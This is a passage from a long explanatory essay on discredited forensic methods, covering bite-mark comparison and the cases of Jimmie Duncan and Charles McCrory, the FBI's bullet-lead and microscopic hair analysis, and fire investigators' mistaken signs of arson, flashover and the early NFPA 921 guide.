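An examiner first decides whether an injury is a bite by looking for the curves of the upper and lower jaws and the marks of individual teeth. The examiner photographs the injury beside a scale, swabs it for saliva and takes a cast of the suspect's teeth. In the traditional method, the examiner traces the biting edges of the cast onto a transparent sheet and lays the sheet over a life-size photograph of the injury. If gaps, chips and crooked teeth line up with features of the mark, the examiner may conclude that the suspect could have made it. In earlier decades, many examiners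 went further and said the suspect had made the mark.

This reasoning holds only if people's front teeth differ enough to tell one person from another, skin records those differences faithfully, and examiners can interpret the resulting marks. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Bitemark Analysis* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They considered more than 400 sources and found that the data supported none of the three premises. NIST (2023) finalised the review the following March with minor updates and the same conclusions.

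### The evidence on teeth, skin and examiners

Scientific doubts about identifying people from bites on skin are older than the use of such evidence in American courts. In 1960 Ron Fearnhead, of the London Hospital Medical College, matched bites in cheese, apples and chocolate to models of the teeth that had made them. He then found a model from outside the experiment that fitted the marks just as perfectly. He concluded that courts should never admit identifications based on bruises left by teeth.

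Supporters of the method could cite a much larger number from 1984, when the dentist Raymond Rawson and colleagues examined 397 wax bites and calculated that the teeth of the lower jaw could take up about 6 trillion combinations of positions. Multiplying together about 135 possible positions for each of six front teeth gives a number of that size. But we cannot infer from it how rarely two people's teeth match unless all positions are equally common and each tooth's position is independent of its neighbours'. Independence is unlikely because teeth in the same jaw crowd each other. Sauerwein and colleagues point out that Rawson's team did not test for such correlations or compare the bites with one another, although 397 bites make 78,606 pairs.

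In 2011, Mary Bush and colleagues repeated the analysis with three-dimensional scans of 344 dental casts. They found that some arrangements of teeth were more common than others and that similar sets of teeth turned up more often than Rawson had reported. Rawson had earlier testified that Ray Krone's teeth matched a bite on a murdered bar worker in Phoenix. An Arizona court sentenced Krone to death in 1992, and DNA evidence cleared him ten years later.

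Even if everyone's teeth were unique, two people could leave the same bruise. In a 2015 experiment, Lewis and Marroquin pressed tooth-shaped stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions. The width of a single tooth mark was off by up to 53.8 percent, and the width of the whole arch by up to 41.9 percent. The distortion also varied within a single mark, so an examiner can't correct for it by resizing the photograph.

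Researchers who made bites in cadaver skin found that no two bites from one set of teeth looked the same. In another cadaver study, about 16 percent of the sets of teeth from people other than the biter fitted the bite too well to exclude. At that rate, an examiner would be unable to exclude about 1,600 of a town's 10,000 adults. Real cases are probably harder, because living victims struggle and their skin swells and heals.

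The evidence about examiners is, if anything, worse. Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty (2015) tested a decision tree that the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the body that certifies dentists for this work, had drafted for its members. They showed 39 bite-mark analysts photographs from 100 cases and asked three questions about each:

- whether the photograph contained enough information to judge if the injury was a human bite
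- whether it was a human bite, was not one, or was merely suggestive of one
- whether it showed distinct arches and individual tooth marks

At least 90 percent of the analysts agreed on all three answers in only 8 of the 100 cases. The three questions covered only steps that come before comparing the marks with anyone's teeth.

The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had independently established what caused each injury. But disagreement limits how accurate examiners can be. If 39 of them split 24 to 15 on a yes-or-no question, at most 24 can be right. In a 2016 study by Reesu and Brown, members of the British Association for Forensic Odontology disagreed similarly, including over whether marks came from adults or children, or from humans or animals. Some changed their answers when the researchers showed them the same marks eight weeks later. Bite-mark analysis therefore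 has problems with repeatability as well as validity, whereas two polygraph examiners can at least learn to score a chart alike.

Better equipment solves only part of the problem. Computer-made overlays are more consistent than hand tracing, and three-dimensional scanners can measure some distances to within a fraction of a millimetre. But if the skin has distorted the bite mark, a precise scan will reproduce the distortion.

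### How one California case became a precedent

Bite marks on skin entered American courts as evidence mainly through *People v. Marx* (1975), a California case in which the killer of an elderly woman had bitten her nose. The wound was unusually deep, and investigators exhumed the body to take an impression of the bite. Three dentists testified that the bite matched Walter Marx's teeth.

The appeals court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. This should have been a serious obstacle under *Frye*, which required general acceptance among scientists. The court avoided this obstacle by reasoning that the dentists had used ordinary, accepted tools such as X-rays, models and photographs, and that whoever decided the case could look at these and judge the match without taking the experts' word for it.

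That reasoning leaves out the most important information, which is how many other people's teeth would resemble the mark equally well. Nobody can tell this just by seeing that two patterns look alike, and the dentists had no data on it either.

Later courts relied on *Marx* without repeating its caution. In 1976 an Illinois appeals court upheld Richard Milone's murder conviction, although dentists had testified on both sides about a bite on the victim's thigh. The court cited *Marx* and treated bite-mark matching as a logical extension of the principle that everyone's teeth are unique. Judges elsewhere then had two decisions to cite, and soon many more. The method became famous in 1979, when the dentist Richard Souviron testified in Florida that the serial killer Ted Bundy's crooked teeth matched a bite on one of his victims. Each new ruling made the method look more widely accepted, but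 the added acceptance came from judges, and none of these cases included a test of how often dentists were right.

The certifying board, founded in 1976, also made it easier for courts to find that experts accepted the method. A prosecutor could now call a witness with a professional credential from a field with its own standards. But the credential showed that a dentist had met the board's requirements, which is no evidence that the method works. Most people in a position to accept or reject bite-mark comparison also practised it, so their acceptance was weak evidence that it worked.

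The board's first guidelines for bite marks, published in 1986, were voluntary. A study in 2003 found that practitioners mostly followed the procedures for collecting evidence but were inconsistent about photographs and impressions. Over the years the board restricted what its members could conclude. Under its 2018 standards, an examiner may say only that a person's teeth are excluded, that they are not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The word "match" is not an approved term.

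This was an improvement because it stopped dentists from claiming to have found the one possible biter. But telling a jury that a defendant is "not excluded" can still badly hurt the defendant's case. The phrase would apply to 1,600 adults in the imaginary town above, and nobody knows how many people it would apply to for a real injury.

### Official reviews and the replies to them

In 2009, the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, usually called the National Academy of Sciences report. Its committee found too little scientific evidence to support conclusively matching a bite mark to a person. It also found that the field had never set a standard for the number or quality of features a mark must have to count as evidence. But the committee thought it reasonable to assume that examiners could sometimes reliably rule out a suspect.

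In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state advisory body, recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until researchers had, among other things, established criteria for recognising a human bite and shown that examiners applied them consistently and correctly. The commission had taken up a complaint about the case of Steven Chaney, whom a Dallas jury had convicted of murder after a dentist put the odds that someone else had made the bite at one in a million.

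Later that year the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising Barack Obama, reviewed several methods of comparing forensic evidence. It asked whether studies had shown each method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and judged bite-mark analysis to be "far from meeting such standards". It also thought the method was unlikely to be made valid and advised the government against investing much in trying.

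Prosecutors objected to the whole PCAST report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on admissibility. The National District Attorneys Association complained that the panel had ignored a large body of research by practising forensic scientists. That complaint may have had merit for fingerprints or firearms, but it was weak for bite marks, because the practitioners' own research had found that they could not agree on which marks were bites.

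The dentists conceded more than the prosecutors did. In 2023 the certifying board and two other organisations, one of them a section of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), replied jointly to NIST in the AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They wrote that the profession had long ago stopped attributing bites to individuals. They accepted that it was uncertain how accurately skin records teeth, that disagreement among examiners was a major problem, and that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong.

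But the dentists argued that the known misidentifications came from the 1980s and 1990s, and that critics were judging present-day dentists by standards the field had given up. They also asked how many bite-mark opinions DNA had confirmed, which is a fair question. Nobody has compiled a list of successes to compare with the known wrongful convictions. Without such a list, however, the dentists can't show that the new standards have made examiners more accurate. Narrower wording reduces the harm of a mistaken comparison without making the comparison itself more reliable.

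The organisations also suggested that studies like Freeman and Pretty's might reveal poor training and unclear criteria, and that NIST should have consulted more dentists. Forensic dentists did help plan the 2019 workshop that informed the NIST review, and the organisers sought dentists with differing views. The point about training may be correct, but an examiner with poor training and no clear criteria can still send someone to prison.

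NIST concluded that the evidence did not support using bite marks even to exclude people, a harsher conclusion than the council's in 2009. The organisations' strongest objection was that a dentist might clear an adult suspect if a mark plainly came from a child, and that NIST had not examined whether distortion is ever bad enough to confuse a child's bite with an adult's. The dentists are probably right that some exclusions are safe, but nobody has measured which ones. Such research is hard to do because ethics boards are reluctant to approve experiments in which volunteers are injured by bites.

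The dentists also asked why critics oppose bite-mark testimony for the prosecution but call on forensic dentists for the defence. Dentists had, for example, helped to overturn the conviction of Robert Lee Stinson, who spent 23 years in a Wisconsin prison. The critics' position is less inconsistent than the dentists suggested, because an expert doesn't need a valid method of identifying people from bruises to explain that a bruise can't identify anyone.

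None of the reviewing bodies could bind a court, but the NIST review soon led a national forensic science standards organisation, which NIST supports, to change the remit of its dental subcommittee. *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023) quotes the new remit, under which the subcommittee "does not develop standards on bitemark recognition, comparison, and identification".

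### Jimmie Duncan

People who had already been convicted gained little from these reviews at first. At trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Once appeals are over, courts treat the conviction as final, and the prisoner must find a legal ground for reopening the case and bear the burden of proof. These rules spare victims and witnesses repeated trials, but they also preserve convictions based on evidence that experts would no longer defend.

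In 1993 Jimmie Duncan was looking after his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux, in West Monroe, Louisiana. He said he left her in the bath while he washed dishes and returned to find her face down in the water. The authorities sent her body to Steven Hayne, a pathologist in Mississippi, who reported bite marks and consulted a dentist, Michael West. *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) describes a video of the examination that shows West repeatedly grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's face and arm.

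By the time of Duncan's trial in 1998, the certifying board had suspended West for misidentifying tooth marks, so he did not testify, but prosecutors still used the bite marks. The jury never saw the video (French, 2025) and sentenced Duncan to death. West has since said that he no longer considers the method reliable enough for court.

West's conduct was far worse than an honest mistake, and most bite-mark convictions involved nothing like it. But the weakness of the method made such conduct easier to hide, because without an agreed test for a true match, the jury had little chance of telling a manufactured mark from a real one.

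The journalist Radley Balko raised serious doubts about the case in 2009, the year of the National Academy of Sciences report. Duncan did not get a new evidentiary hearing until 2024. In April 2025 Judge Alvin Sharp threw out the conviction after experts testified that the bite-mark analysis was indefensible. New medical evidence also suggested that Haley had drowned by accident, perhaps because of earlier head injuries. Prosecutors asked the higher courts to restore the death sentence, arguing that bite-mark analysis had been accepted at the time of the trial and that some experts still found it useful. Haley's mother, Allison Layton Statham, testified in July that she believed Duncan was innocent, and he left prison on bail in November.

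The Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Sharp's decision on June 29, 2026. The ruling was the court's first use of a 2021 state law on factual innocence, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* (Reutter, 2026). Duncan had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that "no rational juror" would have convicted him of first-degree murder after hearing the new evidence. Chief Justice John Weimer compared bite-mark analysis to the old practice of throwing accused witches into lakes to see whether they floated (Finn, 2026, *La. Supreme Court overturns conviction*). Duncan was the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that relied partly on West or Hayne, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (Webster, 2026).

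Steve Tew, the district attorney, has said he will try Duncan again. He told the court that he did not need bite marks to show that Duncan was alone with the child, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. This proves little, since Duncan has always admitted being there. The dispute is over whether anyone killed her, and the discredited evidence was central to the state's case that someone had. *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, 2026) reports that Tew has until June 2027 to decide. In early September 2026, Duncan was renting an apartment, working nights in a Walmart warehouse and still waiting for the decision.

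Government lawyers don't always resist challenges to bite-mark convictions. A new Oregon law lists bite-mark analysis as discredited, and in June 2026 the state's attorneys agreed that the law required a court to vacate Robert Lyons's conviction for a 1989 murder in Eugene. Bowers (2026), in *Forensics*, notes that the local district attorney must still decide whether to retry him.

### Charles McCrory

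Charles McCrory's wife, Julie Bonds, was murdered in Andalusia, Alabama, in 1985. The Innocence Project, which helps represent McCrory, says that the district attorney declined to prosecute him for lack of evidence and that Bonds's family hired private lawyers to do it, as Alabama law allows. They sent photographs of an injury to Souviron, the dentist from the Bundy trial, and he matched it to McCrory's teeth. The prosecution also had a witness who had seen a car like McCrory's near the house. Hairs found in Bonds's hand belonged to neither her nor McCrory.

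Souviron later withdrew his testimony. On the eve of a hearing in April 2021, prosecutors offered to release McCrory from prison if he pleaded guilty, according to The Intercept's *A Bogus Bite Mark Sent Him to Prison for Murder* (2022). He refused, and at the hearing the defence presented expert testimony that the injuries were not bites. The offer seems inconsistent with a belief that he was too dangerous to release, although it would have preserved the conviction and let the state avoid a dispute over the evidence.

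In February 2022 the state judge ruled against McCrory by signing findings that the prosecutors had drafted. According to these findings, the verdict could stand even though the expert had changed his mind, because jurors could have matched the teeth to the injuries without an expert. The court in *Marx* had used much the same argument 47 years earlier to admit the experts' testimony.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that it was not yet ready for the Court, but she wrote about how hard it is to overturn a conviction once scientists have discredited the evidence behind it. She thought hundreds or thousands of innocent people might be in prison for this reason.

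On September 21, 2026, federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. vacated McCrory's conviction, calling the case against him "thin" and bite-mark analysis "nothing more than rank speculation". Huffaker gave Alabama six months to begin a retrial or release him. In October, the state's attorney general asked the judge to reconsider, and McCrory's lawyers asked for bail. Segura and Smith (2026), in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder*, reported on October 28 that McCrory, who was 26 when police accused him, was still in prison after more than 40 years. They expected the state's appeals to last into 2027.

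## Hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis at the FBI

Independent dentists gave the bite-mark testimony, and no single institution could have stopped them. The FBI laboratory had more control over its methods. In 2005 it abandoned a chemical test for matching bullets, about 18 months after a scientific review criticised the test. But its examiners spent decades exaggerating what they could learn by comparing hairs under a microscope, and that method is still in use.

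### How examiners linked a bullet to a box

Firearms examiners usually compare the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on a bullet. They can't do this if police have no gun or the bullet has broken into fragments, so the FBI developed a chemical alternative, which it first tried after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, judged those early results too weak to support any match. By the early 1980s the FBI laboratory was nevertheless using the method routinely for state and local police, and no other laboratory used it, according to *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes* (Solomon, 2007), part of a joint investigation by the Washington Post and *60 Minutes*.

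Lead for American bullets comes mainly from recycled car batteries and contains small amounts of elements such as antimony, copper and arsenic. Examiners measured three of these elements at first and seven from 1996. In the seven-element version, they took three samples from each bullet, averaged the readings for each element, and set a range of two standard deviations (a measure of how much repeated readings vary) on either side of the average. If the ranges for a crime-scene fragment and a suspect's bullet overlapped for all seven elements, the examiner called the two "analytically indistinguishable".

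The FBI's measurements of bullet lead were good. *Forensic Analysis* (2004), a review that the FBI requested from a National Research Council committee of scientists and lawyers, judged the instruments the best available but criticized the rule for declaring a match. Bullets matched if the ranges around their average measurements overlapped, which could happen when the averages were as much as four standard deviations apart. An examiner whose readings varied more got wider ranges and so found matches more easily. The laboratory's written procedure, called chaining, was also flawed because it put bullets A, B and C in one group if A matched B and B matched C, even if A and C were clearly different.

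The FBI put the risk of a false match at 1 in 2,500. Even at that rate, a fragment would match about 3.6 million of the 9 billion bullets that manufacturers produced each year.

### Why a chemical match meant so little

A smelter may melt 100 tons of lead in one pot and cast it into blocks. The bullet maker squeezes each block into wire and cuts the wire into slugs. Slugs, finished bullets and loaded cartridges may all wait in bins, where leftovers from earlier runs mix with new ones. The National Research Council calculated that one uniform volume of lead could yield anything from 12,000 to 35 million small .22-calibre bullets, enough at the upper end to fill 700,000 boxes of 50, so bullets from different people's boxes might match perfectly. FBI researchers had also found as many as 14 different compositions in a single box, so two bullets from the same box might not match.

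To weigh a match, a jury would need to know how many other people near the crime owned matching bullets. Suppose a town's only gun shop sold 500 boxes from one melt to 300 customers. A matching bullet could have come from any of them. In a city where shops stocked bullets from hundreds of melts, a match could be much stronger evidence. The examiners lacked the sales figures to tell these situations apart. William Tobin, a metallurgist who had worked in the FBI laboratory for about 25 years, bought bullets at several shops in Alaska and found that many with the same composition and manufacturing date were on sale in the same community. The council could not establish how common this was, because figures on ammunition distribution either did not exist or were commercial secrets. It concluded that experts should not give any probability that a bullet came from the defendant.

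The FBI's own examiners had warned it earlier, in a 1991 study. They found identical compositions in bullets packaged 15 months apart, and several compositions within single boxes. They wrote that the mixed boxes should significantly affect how examiners interpreted results. Yet the study's main author, Ernest Peele, testified in Colorado in 1997 that he would expect two bullets with exactly the same composition to have come from the same box.

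Another examiner, John Riley, told a Florida jury that a group of bullets had come from one box, or else from another box made at the same place on about the same date. The council printed both possibilities, but Solomon quoted only the first. Including the second made the claim more careful but not much more informative, since the jury still didn't know how many such boxes there were. In a Texas murder case, Riley put the likelihood that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at 0.000025 percent, "give or take a zero". He later conceded that a batch could contain several hundred thousand bullets.

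### William Tobin and the end of the test

Shortly before Tobin retired, Jacqueline Behn asked him to look at the bullet evidence against her brother Michael, a murder defendant in New Jersey. The bureau did not allow him to help while he worked there, but he investigated the method after retiring in 1998. Gallagher (2005) suggests in *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* that Behn's efforts to clear her brother may have led to the method's end.

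Chemists had always done the FBI's bullet matching, and Tobin doubted their assumptions about how factories handle metal. He joined Erik Randich, a metallurgist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and by 2001 they had finished a study showing that the lead's composition could change during the production of a single batch. Tobin then began to testify for defendants. He said that courts and practitioners had been "seduced by the sophistication of the analytical instrumentation". In the published cases the council found, every court that considered the evidence admitted it until a federal judge in Illinois excluded it in December 2003.

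By then the laboratory's director, Dwight Adams, had asked the National Research Council to review the test. The council's committee recommended better statistics but did not tell the FBI to stop. It said examiners could still testify that a match made a common source of lead more likely, but should not mention boxes of ammunition. Adams decided that testimony this general, which was all the evidence supported, would be of no value to jurors, and the FBI permanently ended the test on September 1, 2005.

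### How slowly the FBI told people convicted with bullet evidence

From the early 1980s to 2004, the FBI laboratory used bullet-lead analysis in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors used the results at trial in fewer than 20 percent of them, according to an FBI press release (2007). When the bureau ended the test, it wrote to about 300 agencies that had received positive results and asked them to pass the letter to prosecutors. It also wrote to national groups of prosecutors and defence lawyers, but not to individual defendants.

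In its letters, the FBI played down the problem. It said that it "still firmly supports the scientific foundation of bullet lead analysis" and that the effect on past reports had not been addressed. But the head of its chemistry unit had already applied one of the council's recommended methods to 436 cases and found at least seven results that would change. With another method, most results in a sample of 100 bullets changed. In at least two cases, the bureau also gave prosecutors affidavits to help defend old convictions. One affidavit gave the largest possible batch of .22 bullets as 1.3 million, while the council had said 35 million.

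Prisoners typically had two to four years to appeal on the basis of new scientific evidence, and that time was running out. The FBI began a systematic review of trial testimony only in November 2007, after the journalists had presented their findings. It promised to notify the prosecutors in each case where it found a problem, so defendants still depended on prosecutors to tell them.

Solomon described different outcomes for those who did challenge their convictions. Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial for Gemar Clemons in 2006. A New Jersey court reversed Michael Behn's conviction, but prosecutors convicted him again using other evidence. In North Carolina, a jury had convicted Lee Wayne Hunt of a double murder, and bullet lead was the only forensic evidence against him. The courts refused Hunt a new trial even though state prosecutors conceded that the analysis lacked scientific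 support and a lawyer for Hunt's dead co-defendant said his client had acted alone.

### "Consistent with" and "matches"

Hair comparison was far more common than bullet-lead analysis. An examiner collects about 50 hairs from a suspect and compares them under a microscope with a hair from the crime scene, looking at more than 20 features. Hairs from one head vary, so the 50 hairs may together show every feature of the crime-scene hair even if no single hair has them all. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes it easier to associate a hair with the wrong person.

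If the features fit, an examiner can properly say only that the hair is "consistent with" the suspect's, meaning that the suspect is one of the people who could have left it. "Matches" suggests that the suspect did leave it. Nobody had reliable figures on how many people share a given set of features, so an examiner could not say whether the hair could have come from ten people or ten million.

Prosecutors sometimes overstated testimony that examiners had worded carefully. In the prosecution of several teenagers over the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park, an examiner testified that hairs on one defendant "could have" come from the victim. The prosecutor told the jury in her closing speech that the hairs "matched". After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said the hairs were not suitable for comparison.

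By 1985, senior FBI staff accepted that hair comparison could not identify a person. That year the bureau hosted an international symposium where specialists discussed what examiners could properly say in court, but adopted no formal guidance afterwards. Its hair examiners had no written standards for explaining results to juries until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony* (2015), an Associated Press report.

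### The comparison with mitochondrial DNA

Mitochondrial DNA gave researchers a way to check microscopic hair comparisons, because laboratories can often recover it from a hair with no root. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hair examinations from cases submitted to the FBI between 1996 and 2000. Examiners using microscopes had associated 80 of the hairs with a known person, and DNA showed that nine of these, or 11 percent, came from someone else.

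The true share of wrong associations may have been higher than 11 percent, because maternal relatives, and some unrelated people, have the same mitochondrial DNA. The 11 percent also depends on how often the hairs being compared really came from the suspect, so it is not a false positive rate. Police had presumably sent hairs from people they already had reason to suspect. If the odds that the suspect had left the hair had been a tenth as high, fewer than half of the associations would have been right.

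Houck and Budowle concluded that microscopy was useful and worked best in combination with DNA analysis. Some of the nine may not have been mistakes of observation, since two people's hairs can look alike, but this is a reason not to convict anyone on the resemblance. DNA analysis also gave results for 66 hairs that examiners had found unsuitable for the microscope or could not classify, so it was usable on more hairs as well as better at telling people apart.

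### The FBI's review of its hair testimony

The Justice Department had known about problems in the hair unit for years. An earlier review of misconduct at the laboratory ended in 2004, but the department gave the results only to prosecutors. Prosecutors told the defence in fewer than half of the 250 cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Review Found FBI Hair Analysis Flaws in 250 Cases*. In 2009 a court cleared Donald Gates, whom a jury had convicted in 1982 after an FBI examiner called his hairs "microscopically indistinguishable" from those on a victim's body. In 2012 the bureau agreed to a wider review with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

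This time the department promised to notify defendants directly. It also agreed, for the first time, not to use missed deadlines and similar procedural objections against them. But the review stopped for 11 months after a dispute over method. During the pause, Florida's Supreme Court rejected an appeal by James Duckett, a death-row prisoner whose conviction had relied partly on an FBI hair match, according to the Washington Post's *Federal review stalled after finding forensic errors by FBI lab unit spanned two decades*.

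In April 2015 the FBI announced that its examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials reviewed so far in which they had used hair to link a defendant to a crime. Thirty-three of the defendants in those 257 trials had been sentenced to death. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90% of Cases* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* puts the figure at 26 of 27.

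Reviewers counted three kinds of error: implying that a hair could have come from only one person, giving a probability without valid data, and citing the examiner's long experience as proof of accuracy. They found overstated testimony in 96 percent of the trials. This figure does not measure how often the hair came from someone else, and many of these defendants may be guilty.

By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts, but in only about half of 1,729 laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. But the reports were shorter, and many may have come from cases that ended in guilty pleas, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

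As of December 2023, the FBI had never announced that the review was complete. It had not published the names of the cases, the transcripts or a breakdown of the errors, so it is very difficult for outsiders to establish how many convictions the review affected. At most 17 states had begun their own audits, and none had published results. Cole and colleagues found at least 129 people whose wrongful convictions had relied at least partly on hair comparison. FBI examiners had testified in 19 of the 125 cases they analysed. The rest involved state or local examiners, most of whom had used the cautious language that the FBI considered appropriate. Correcting the wording alone would therefore not have prevented many of the known mistakes. How risky the cautious language is in general remains unclear, because nobody knows how often examiners used it in sound convictions.

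### Why the FBI dropped only one of the methods

The FBI stopped bullet matching 14 years after its own 1991 study, so the withdrawal looks less swift when counted from then. That is still much shorter than the 27 years between the hair symposium and written standards for testimony.

Bullet-lead analysis was easier to end than hair comparison, partly because the FBI was the only laboratory doing it. It matched bullets by their lead in roughly a hundred cases a year, and few careers depended on the practice, which its director could end with one decision. Hair comparison featured in more than 23,000 FBI cases, and the bureau had trained several hundred state and local examiners whom it did not control.

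The bullet claims were also easier to refute. Critics could check an examiner's claim that two bullets came from one box against factory records and the contents of other boxes, and any judge could understand the figure of 35 million. The hair examiners' phrase "consistent with" is so vague that it is hardly ever false. Yet both methods lacked much the same information, since nobody knew how many other people had similar hair or similar bullets. The FBI treated this gap as a reason to give up the bullet test but went on using hair comparison.

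DNA testing explains part of the difference. It exposed errors in hair cases, but it also gave hair comparison a more defensible role. Rowe (2001), in *Current Status of Microscopical Hair Comparisons*, had urged police and courts to treat a microscopic association as provisional until DNA confirmed it. The Department of Justice has since accepted that microscopy cannot identify a person, and its examiners assess associated hairs for DNA testing. Hair comparison used this way provides an investigative lead that DNA can check independently. No comparable test could expose errors in bullet cases or check a new match, so the FBI could not keep bullet matching as a preliminary step.

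## Fire investigation and false findings of arson

A mistaken finding of arson can lead investigators to treat an accident as a crime, whereas a mistaken hair or bullet comparison links the wrong person to a real crime. In these fire cases, the only possible suspect is often the person who got out of the house alive. By 2017 the National Registry of Exonerations had counted 63 people cleared of arson convictions since 1991, though not all of those cases involved faulty fire science.

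### The old signs of arson

For decades, American investigators relied mainly on the damage to judge whether someone had set a fire. They looked for traces of an accelerant, a fuel such as gasoline that an arsonist pours to make a fire spread. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 09.01* (2011) describes the signs they used and what scientists have since learned about each.

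| Sign | What investigators inferred | What else causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Crazed glass, covered in short cracks | The fire burned unusually fast and hot | Water from fire hoses hitting hot glass |
| Puddle-shaped burns on the floor | Someone poured fuel there | Melting carpet, radiant heat, burning debris |
| Deep char and burning at floor level | Fuel on the floor | Radiant heat in a room that is fully on fire |
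| Several separate burned areas | Someone lit several fires | Radiant heat and burning material that falls |
| Discoloured or chipped concrete | Burning liquid | Sustained heat from any source |
| Melted aluminium | Only an accelerant burns that hot | An ordinary fire in a furnished room |

Older investigators passed these rules on to younger ones. Carpenter, Churchward and three other fire experts describe the training in *Report on the Peer Review of the Expert Testimony*, a 2006 review for the Innocence Project. At weekend seminars, instructors typically lit test fires with a flammable liquid and put them out early. Trainees therefore saw how a floor burns where someone has poured fuel, but never saw how it burns after an accidental fire has engulfed the room.

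In 1977 a federal survey warned that the signs investigators used to identify arson had "received little or no scientific testing" and recommended experiments. One of its aims was to prevent court rulings that might exclude the evidence. Three years later the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, printed several of the signs in a handbook although nobody had done the experiments, and other textbooks copied them. The same handbook explained how a fire engulfs a room, which should have made readers doubt the signs.

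### Flashover

A fire in the open loses most of its heat to the air above. In a room, the ceiling traps it:

1. Hot gases rise from the first burning object, perhaps a sofa, and spread along the ceiling until they meet the walls.
2. They collect in a layer that grows deeper and hotter.
3. The layer radiates heat onto the furniture and floor below.
4. At about 1,100 to 1,200 °F (roughly 600 to 650 °C), the layer radiates enough heat to ignite nearly every exposed surface that burns easily, including the carpet. This is flashover.
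5. Flames fill the room and use up most of the oxygen. The fire now burns most fiercely where fresh air reaches it, which may be far from where it started.

A fire that has passed flashover can produce the marks listed in the table without any poured fuel. Synthetic carpet melts as it burns and leaves irregular shapes that look like spilled liquid. Foam drips from a mattress and burns underneath the bed. The floor is often damaged more than the ceiling, because a plasterboard ceiling contains water and resists fire for some time, while carpet and wood do not. High heat isn't evidence of arson either, since gasoline and wood flames reach almost the same temperature when they have plenty of air.

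In the 1990s the US Fire Administration burned rooms with and without accelerants and found that marks on the floor were not a reliable sign of poured fuel once a room had passed flashover. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the only credible way to show that a liquid caused such a mark is to detect traces of it through laboratory testing.

### The Lime Street test

Investigators had begun to learn this from a fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida. In October 1990, firefighters found two women, one of them pregnant, and four children dead there (*Nightmare on Lime Street*, 2013). Suspicion fell on Gerald Lewis, the husband of one of the women, who said the fire was an accident. John Lentini, a fire investigator who worked on the case and later chaired the 2006 review, at first thought the evidence pointed to arson. He calculated that the house would have taken about 20 minutes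 to reach flashover, according to the public radio station KENW (2011).

In 1991 investigators set fire to an identical house nearby that was awaiting demolition, starting the fire in the way Lewis said the first one had begun. The house reached flashover in less than five minutes, and prosecutors dropped the case. The test disproved the assumption that only an accelerant could have made the first fire spread so fast, though it couldn't establish how that fire started.

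### Where the fire began

An investigator who can't tell where a fire began will probably look for its cause in the wrong place. If the investigator finds no heater or faulty wiring there, they may conclude that someone set the fire. In *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior*, Carman (2013) reports a test of the ability to locate a fire's origin, held at a 2005 training seminar. Carman worked for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that investigates arson.

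Professional builders constructed two nearly identical rooms for the exercise, each 12 feet by 14 with one open doorway and the same bedroom furniture. ATF staff lit a fire in a different part of each room and let it burn for a few minutes past flashover. Hours later, 53 fire investigators who had not seen the fires looked briefly around both rooms without moving any debris. They then named the quarter of each room where they thought the fire had started.

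Three of the 53 investigators were right about where the fire began in the first room, and a different three were right about the second. If they had all guessed at random, about 13 would have been right each time. To do so much worse than chance, most of them must have followed a misleading clue, and Carman suggests it was the severe burning on the wall opposite the doorway. In both rooms, air rushing in through the door had fed the flames there after flashover, but investigators had learned that the worst damage marks where a fire began. Even the ATF staff who knew where the second fire had started said they could not have worked it out from the burn marks.

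The exercise was harder than real work in some ways, since investigators at a real scene can clear debris, examine wiring and question witnesses. It also covered only two fires, and participants did not have to say whether someone had set them. But instructors at a federal training centre told Carman that fewer than 10 percent of experienced investigators had passed a similar exercise there since the early 1990s. The instructors kept no written records, so this figure is only their recollection.

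### NFPA 921 and the resistance to it

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire safety standards, set up a committee in 1985 because it considered fire investigations unreliable. In its 1992 guide, NFPA 921, the committee told investigators to form hypotheses about a fire and test them against all the evidence, including evidence that did not fit. It also corrected mistaken beliefs about several of the old signs of arson, including crazed glass.

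It contained some errors at first. The 1995 edition said that investigators could often trace a V-shaped burn on a wall down to the place where the fire began. The Texas commission says such a mark shows only that something burned there at some point.

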